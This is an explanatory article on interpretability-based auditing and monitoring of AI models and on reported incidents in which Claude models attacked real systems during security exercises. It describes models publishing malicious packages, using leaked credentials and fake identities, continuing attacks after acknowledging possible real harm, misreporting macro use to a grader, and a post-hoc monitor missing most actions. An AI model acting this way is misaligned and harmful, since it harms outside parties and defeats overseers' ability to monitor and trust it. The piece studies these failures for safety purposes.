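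These results show that the measure responds to information about testing, but they leave open whether Opus 4.6 or the verbalizer inferred that the prompt was a test. The verbalizer is a copy of Claude and can recognize benchmark formats. Given an activation that represents a bug report in a well-known format, it might add the benchmark's name on its own. Some descriptions did name SWE-bench. More realistic prompts would lower the count even if the verbalizer were adding the name, because they remove the format. Adding a test vector shows only that the verbalizer can read a signal when one is present. The researchers acknowledge that a verbalizer could infer things that the activation does not contain.

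Asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from a test would take much less compute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the NLA because a model answering that question might lie, and because it can reread the whole transcript and notice cues it had missed. Both arguments are reasonable, but a linear probe on the activations might avoid the same problems.

How much a model's awareness of being tested affects the result depends on the type of test. A programming score still reflects ability if the model recognises the benchmark, unless it has memorised the answer or has a reason to underperform. In the destructive-action test, the model could have behaved well because it recognised the test. The 16% can't be used to correct the result, because the share of runs that suspicion affected could be higher or lower. Validators could compare behaviour in flagged and unflagged runs,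 or repeat the test while steering the model away from awareness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that awareness of evaluation may be more common than the company believes.

### The auditing game without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on a model whose hidden behavior was already known, the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that secretly exploited the biases of reward models. The investigator was an automated agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the main comparison, it had no access to the model's training data, which the human teams that solved this auditing game had used.

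The agent identified the hidden motive in 12–15% of runs with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools such as a sparse autoencoder. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate in it, and found descriptions that linked the chocolate to known biases of reward models. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the chocolate with the other behaviours.

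The agent still failed at least 85% of the time, and several conditions helped it:

- The NLA had trained only on general text, but it started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained the planted information. A real auditor could do the same.
- The researchers read activations from just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. An NLA at two-thirds of the depth, their usual choice, mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.
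- They had extended the earlier grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals. They checked the new rules against 22 reports that two of them had graded by hand.

The NLA's benefit depended on which training data the agent could search. When the agent could search only the early training data, which included the planted documents, it found them almost immediately and the NLA added nothing. When it could search all the training data, it tended to look in the later stages, where the documents weren't, and the NLA improved its results. The NLA mainly helped to explain odd behaviours that the agent had already noticed, and didn't significantly increase the number it found.

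### Descriptions that repeat the text

A description may also be true but tell the auditor nothing new. A verbalizer can lower its error by reproducing the text that the target was reading, and NLAs sometimes quote whole sentences from it. They can't copy all of it, because their descriptions are shorter than 500 tokens and the training texts were longer. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably score well on all five tasks they used to track the NLAs' progress.

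A better test uses models trained to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without ever writing it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing verbalizers to twelve such models without retraining. The verbalizers' descriptions included the secret word at 14–27% of token positions. Since the word never appears in the models' answers, the verbalizers can't have copied it from there, but they could have guessed it from the hints.

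Comparing two models on the same text would help rule that out, because the hints would affect both. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave the verbalizer the difference in activations between each model with a secret word and its original version. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the models, though auditors often have no original version to compare against.

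The computation needed to generate descriptions limits how much of a transcript anyone can check. Describing one activation takes about 500 tokens, so describing the activations for every token of a 10,000-token transcript takes around 5 million. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to do this for longer transcripts, which agents often produce. Training also takes a lot of computation. For Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Probes and sparse autoencoders need far less computation per token, so they are better suited to continuous monitoring.

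### From audits to monitoring

Anthropic also used NLAs in its audit of Claude Mythos Preview, and later to investigate incidents involving Claude Mythos 5. In the Mythos Preview audit, the model had to complete a training task without macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it hadn't. The NLA descriptions referred to misleading the grader, but the model's written output never mentioned doing so.

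*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team turned from fully explaining neural networks towards safety work with nearer-term uses. One reason was that monitors which read only a model's written reasoning may become less effective. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Anthropic now uses tools that translate activations into text as the basis for monitors on deployed models. But the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, which is consistent with how often the tools invented details in the published tests.

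Anthropic therefore has to rely mainly on the other defences, and outside reviewers had doubts about those as well. METR, which evaluates the risks of advanced AI models, examined Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

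Jurkovic and colleagues had doubts about Anthropic's monitoring in general, not NLAs in particular. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact their review, though it made no redactions. The internal version included examples missing from the public one, and these led them to believe that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

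## Did Claude Mythos 5 represent its targets as real?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. A model can also mistake a real environment for a simulation. In 2026, two Claude models attacked real systems while writing that everything around them was simulated.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models got into outsiders' systems during security exercises. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside machines installed, and used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. An internal research model and an early version of Claude Opus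 4.6 each broke into unrelated systems. In a separate July test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5 used false identities to try to get malicious code into a stranger's open-source project. AISI had allowed internet access on purpose, according to its *Incident Report*. The project's maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The hidden variable is whether Mythos 5 represented its targets as real. It may have represented them as simulated and reported this honestly. It may have represented them as probably real but written that they were simulated. Or it may never have settled the question and written whatever let the task continue. A developer would respond to these cases by improving the model's judgement of evidence, its honesty or its caution under uncertainty, respectively.

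When Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents on 30 July, it described them as closer to operational failures. It said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. Anthropic inferred this from Claude's written reasoning, in which Claude regularly called the internet a simulation. In September the company withdrew the claim, writing that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" based on Claude's own statements. It now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify one's actions.

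### One piece of evidence at a time

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise signs of the real internet. It showed separate copies of the model each tool output from the incident, such as the response to a command, without the surrounding history. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. In its original reasoning, the model clearly made that judgement for only three actions, or about 1%. It treated the output as part of the simulation for 72% of actions and ignored the question for the other 27%.

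One of the three exceptions came at action 81 of nearly 1,900, when the model wrote that a website's defences against bots seemed like those of the real internet. At the next action, it wrote that publishing the package on the real site would be a real attack and not acceptable. It then concluded, with fair confidence, that the internet was simulated.

The gap between 79% and 1% shows that Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence. It is a weaker measure of bias, because the copies were asked a direct question and the original was not. The original also had good reason to expect a simulation, since its prompt said there was no internet access and the first machines it encountered were simulated.

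Enough evidence should still outweigh a strong expectation. Suppose a model starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each output it sees is five times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After three independent outputs, the odds are 99 to 5³, or 99 to 125, and the real internet is the better explanation. The outputs in the incident weren't fully independent, because a perfect replica of the internet would explain all of them. Even so, a model weighing evidence properly would have become less confident that it was in a simulation over hundreds of actions. Giving the isolated copies the original prompt, but none of the model's later reasoning, would help distinguish a reasonable expectation from bias.

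### Questions during the run

Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Around action 70, shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers. The rate dropped to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package at about action 1,400, even though evidence that the internet was real had been growing throughout.

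A reasonable initial expectation does not easily explain this, because it should have made the early answers the most confident that everything was simulated. Without any intent to deceive, the model may have been influenced by rereading its own statements. Each time it wrote that the internet was simulated, the statement became part of the text it used for its next decision. Software twice replaced the run's long history with a summary, a step known as compaction. After the second compaction, the rate of acknowledgement jumped to about 40%, so the answers depended on how the context presented the past.

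The answers also depended on the supposed audience, with acknowledgement of possible harm rising from 13% to 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read. Acknowledgement was slightly less common just after dangerous actions (13%) than after other actions (17%), but the difference is too small to conclude much from.

In some answers, the model conceded a small chance of real harm, and the researchers then asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the concession and said that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it first estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When challenged, it called this a lazy hedge and lowered the estimate to 1–2% or less, although the question had given it no new evidence.

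Anthropic points out that when two answers contradict each other, at least one can't be an honest report of the model's beliefs. But the model may not have had a stable belief to report. Anthropic found that rephrasing a question often changed the answer, which would happen if the model worked out a new answer each time.

### Rerunning edited transcripts

Asking a model about its targets shows how it answers, but not whether the answer affects its actions. Anthropic tested this by resampling, a kind of rerun that can also confirm which step caused a workflow to fail. The researchers changed the evidence just before a harmful action, let the model continue, and had another language model judge whether the first model still took that action.

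The researchers reran the model from action 58, when it was only exploring, and from action 67, when it was about to commit to publishing the package. They added signs that the system was real, such as genuine-looking certificate details, or signs that it was fake. At action 67, the signs that it was real raised from about 11% to 88% the share of reruns in which the model noted that its target might be real, but the share in which it acted outside its intended environment stayed at about 45%. At action 58, the model acted outside that environment in 74% to 89% of reruns, regardless of the evidence.

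The follow-up answers make it less certain that Mythos 5 knew its targets were real and didn't care. At the end of the reruns, the model acknowledged a possible real-world effect in 17% of cases with signs that the target was real, 10% with no edit and 3% with signs that it was fake, and the margins of error for the first two overlapped. The edit at action 67 had changed the model's remarks far more than it changed this answer. The model could also say that a target "may be real" while thinking this very unlikely, so its belief may have changed as little as its behaviour.

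A blunter edit did change the behaviour. When the output included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never published the package by the original route. In 22% of reruns, it looked for a simulated way to publish it instead. So the model's actions did depend on whether it took the target to be real, but only when the evidence was unambiguous. The model may instead have treated the statement as a warning from the organisers rather than as evidence.

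The researchers then tested whether the model was continuing mainly because it had already started. Without a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, the model never stopped. With the reminder immediately before the decision, it stopped in 90% of reruns. With one, two or three of the model's own turns in between, the figure fell to 55%, 45% and 40%. After three turns of its own activity, the model therefore usually continued despite a clear instruction, and Anthropic suspects that the same momentum biased how it interpreted new evidence.

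The resampled runs start from a history that already contains the model's earlier misconduct, so they show what would have changed its behavior from then on, but not what would have kept it from reaching that point.

### Looking for doubts in the activations

None of these tests can show whether Mythos 5 was computing one thing while writing another. To check this, Anthropic used natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in words, and the template lens (T-lens), which compares an activation with the typical activation before a particular word.

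To build the template for a word w, researchers run the model on a large body of text and average its activations at the places just before w appears:

μ_w = average of h where the next word is w.

The method then scores a new activation h by its similarity to μ_w. If h closely resembles the template for "perhaps", the model may be representing uncertainty even if it then writes something else. The method needs no labelled examples of honesty or deceit, but it only produces a score for each word, which doesn't show what the model is uncertain about.

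In sentences where Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated, templates for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" were elevated at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. The sentences themselves contained no such words. The model may have been unsure whether the environment was simulated, but many of its remarks about the simulation were guesses about what it contained, such as whether it included services for receiving text messages. Such guesses could raise this percentage even if the model had no doubt that it was in a simulation.

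The NLAs gave a more direct signal. The model explicitly called the environment simulated in its reasoning at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19%), the NLA descriptions indicated that something was real. The researchers counted only cases where the surrounding text didn't contain the word "real" or question the simulation, because the NLA might otherwise have been repeating the text.

Here too, an innocent reading is possible, because "real" can mean "working" or "genuine of its kind". One description referred to a real payment page that had loaded with a one-dollar button, and a good imitation inside an exercise could naturally be described the same way. Another described a database as real and accessible from the internet, which is harder to read that way.

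The judgement that things were real may also have come from the NLA. Its verbalizer, which started as a copy of Mythos 5, sees a single activation instead of the whole run. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw single tool outputs judged most of them real, so a description could reflect the verbalizer's own judgement rather than a doubt that the original model held. Running the NLA on Mythos 5 in a network with no outside connection would give a baseline. If the NLA also described things as real at 19% of actions there, the original result would be very weak evidence that Mythos 5 represented its targets as real.

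The third signal came from the follow-up questions. Anthropic examined 2,430 answers in which the model said that its actions were harmless and its environment simulated. In 103 of them (4%), the NLA descriptions repeatedly referred to rationalisation, such as the model "building a justification for continuing". An answer counted only if at least ten tokens had such descriptions in at least three of five NLA samples. This threshold helps exclude descriptions that the NLA invents once, but not errors it makes every time.

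Anthropic itself gives a benign reading of this result. The model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated and would probably have continued its task afterwards, so "building a justification for continuing" may just describe the text. An honest model making the same argument in a real simulation might produce the same description.

The company said the internal evidence is inconclusive on its own and only weakly suggests that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state. NLAs can produce false details, and single-word scores are hard to interpret. The company considers agreement between the two tools meaningful, but both read the same model's activations, and here one detected uncertainty while the other detected reality. It trusts the model's written reasoning and follow-up answers more because researchers have more experience interpreting them, although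 both depend on the model knowing why it acted and reporting it honestly.

The isolated copies, the questions and the reruns are the main evidence for biased reasoning, and they would support that conclusion without the activations. The activations add a reason to doubt that the model's confidence was sincere, but they don't establish that it secretly knew its targets were real.

### A model that tested its surroundings

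The internal research model, which Anthropic expects to be about as capable as Mythos 5, behaved differently. When its assigned target shut down partway through the exercise, it used about 50,000 tokens deliberating and running tests to determine whether the internet it could reach was real. It wrongly concluded that it was inside a complete replica.

Isolated copies of the model judged 66% of the evidence from this period to be real, while the original reasoning labelled 31% as real, 38% as simulated and 24% as ambiguous. The original reasoning was therefore biased against judging evidence real, as in Mythos 5. The bias looked smaller here, partly because the comparison covers only a period when the model was actively debating whether its targets were real.

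There were also fewer white-box signals. The NLAs showed a consistent sign of rationalisation at one point in the model's reasoning, after it had established that its internet access was real but kept finding reasons to continue. Otherwise, the analysis found no evidence that the model was withholding doubts or privately treating its environment as real. Its statements may have matched its internal state, but tools this unreliable could also have missed a mismatch.

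The researchers also asked this model 300 times whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. It said no in 225 answers but continued anyway in 210 of those, usually arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing what it would do. Ten of the 210 had a stable rationalisation signal. The researchers found no reliable signal in the comparison answers, where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped.

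This comparison has two weaknesses. If the answers came only from the same question, there were at most 15, and at a rate of 10 in 210, a sample of that size would contain no signals about half the time. Answers that end in stopping also contain no argument for continuing, so the NLA had no such argument to describe.

The research model eventually recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped attacking it. When the researchers replayed this moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. The rate fell to zero when they replaced the company with an obviously fictitious one, and rose to 100% when they started the model's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real. The original decision to stop was therefore partly luck, but it also depended on evidence that the target was real. The model was also more willing to give up than its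 behaviour suggested. When told it could end a broken task without penalty, it did so in every rerun within four turns of finding that its target had shut down.

For Claude Opus 4.7, the important belief was that it was authorised to access its target. When asked whether the target was a real company, it said yes in 89% of answers, but in 75% it also said that it had authorisation to access the system. Adding a record that showed a long-established business barely changed how often it engaged with the target (69% before, 67% after). A notice that access wasn't permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and a direct note from the operator reduced it to zero. Validators who looked only for a belief that the target was simulated would have missed the cause of this incident.

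### Two reports on the AISI test

UK AISI ran its exercise 122 times with seven models and identified 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In August, UK AISI wrote that it couldn't be certain when Mythos 5 understood that it was acting in the real world. UK AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations on 23 October.

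*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports the institute's test of this question. The researchers took the summary that compaction would have produced just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code, and added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model continue with simulated tools or asked it about the maintainer. After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet when allowed to continue, it went on with the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

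These results are close to those of the September reruns, in which a reminder placed just before the decision stopped the model 90% of the time. In both, facts about the target changed what Mythos 5 said much more than what it did, while an explicit prohibition usually worked. The institute's study also found that the problem wasn't unique to this model. Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question, and it was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

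Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common was based on a settings file for an AI coding assistant, which human programmers often have too. Mythos 5 used such arguments more often than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. All the invalid arguments supported continuing the task, which the researchers treat as evidence of "motivated reasoning". But the researchers knew that the maintainer was real, which made bad arguments for the opposite conclusion easier to notice.

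Their evidence is the model's behaviour, its written reasoning and its answers to questions. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to verify the reasoning and the answers, because both come from the model under investigation. The activation readings in the September assessment concern a different incident, so they can't show what Mythos 5 took the maintainer to be.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) focuses on the transcripts. It examines the most serious run in depth and then the eight others in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions, out of 43 runs in total. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic judged the case about as serious as the earlier Mythos 5 incident. It was less extreme in one respect, because the model had first tried to solve the exercise by permitted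 means.

### Better training or better recognition of tests?

Both organisations found that Mythos 5 behaved worst and that newer Claude models behaved much better. The table compares two sets of simulated exercises, the first from Anthropic's September assessment and the second from the institute's October report.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code (AISI) |
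|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Anthropic's measure covers more kinds of behavior, including faking an identity, so its higher figures don't contradict the institute's. Opus 4.8 often reached the text limit in the institute's tests, which may have lowered its score.

According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, while the institute can't rule out that newer models simply recognised the tests. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, but Järviniemi and colleagues found much higher rates in the newer Claude models.

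Anthropic's best evidence for its explanation comes from a training experiment in the September assessment. The researchers took a version of Mythos 5 from partway through training and trained it further with more exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the starting version averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 about 4.1 and the version with the extra exercises about 2.8. Both later versions came from the same starting point, so the difference in training is a credible cause of the difference in scores. But the scores come from simulated tests, and the extra exercises may also have taught the model to recognise such tests.

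These results are harder to interpret because a model tends to behave better when it suspects that its alignment is being tested, but may consider harmful actions acceptable when it thinks its surroundings are simulated. In Anthropic's exercises, the newer models took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was fake. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replication of the incident for a similar reason. In their wider set of scenarios, it stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

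Reading or changing activations could help more here than it did in the original incident. Researchers had steered Opus 4.6 away from awareness of being tested. Doing the same with Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 would show whether they still behave better in these exercises when they are less likely to suspect a test.

### What testing before release had missed

Anthropic had seen milder versions of both problems in earlier models. Its pre-release tests had never included a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real. Anthropic also hadn't been tracking biased reasoning closely during training.

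Anthropic probably added to the problem during training by leaving out early exercises meant to teach Mythos 5 to respect boundaries. It had trained one version with the exercises and one without. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it and now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake.

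Its standard tests now include impossible security exercises, tasks that tempt a model to leave its restricted environment, and a simplified version of an attack by OpenAI's agents. The company is also adapting its tests to cover groups of agents and runs of thousands of turns.

In these incidents, a monitor that reviews transcripts after the fact flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the messages, commands and results, the figure rose to about 50%. But always hiding the reasoning wouldn't be safe, because in the research model's run, the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model hadn't written about the harm it had caused.

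Other monitors now check for attempts to leave a restricted environment and can halt a run in progress. UK AISI is also introducing live monitoring, because it discovered its own incident only when general security software detected unusual network traffic. It now requires a justification for giving a model internet access and checks that each exercise can be solved in the intended way.
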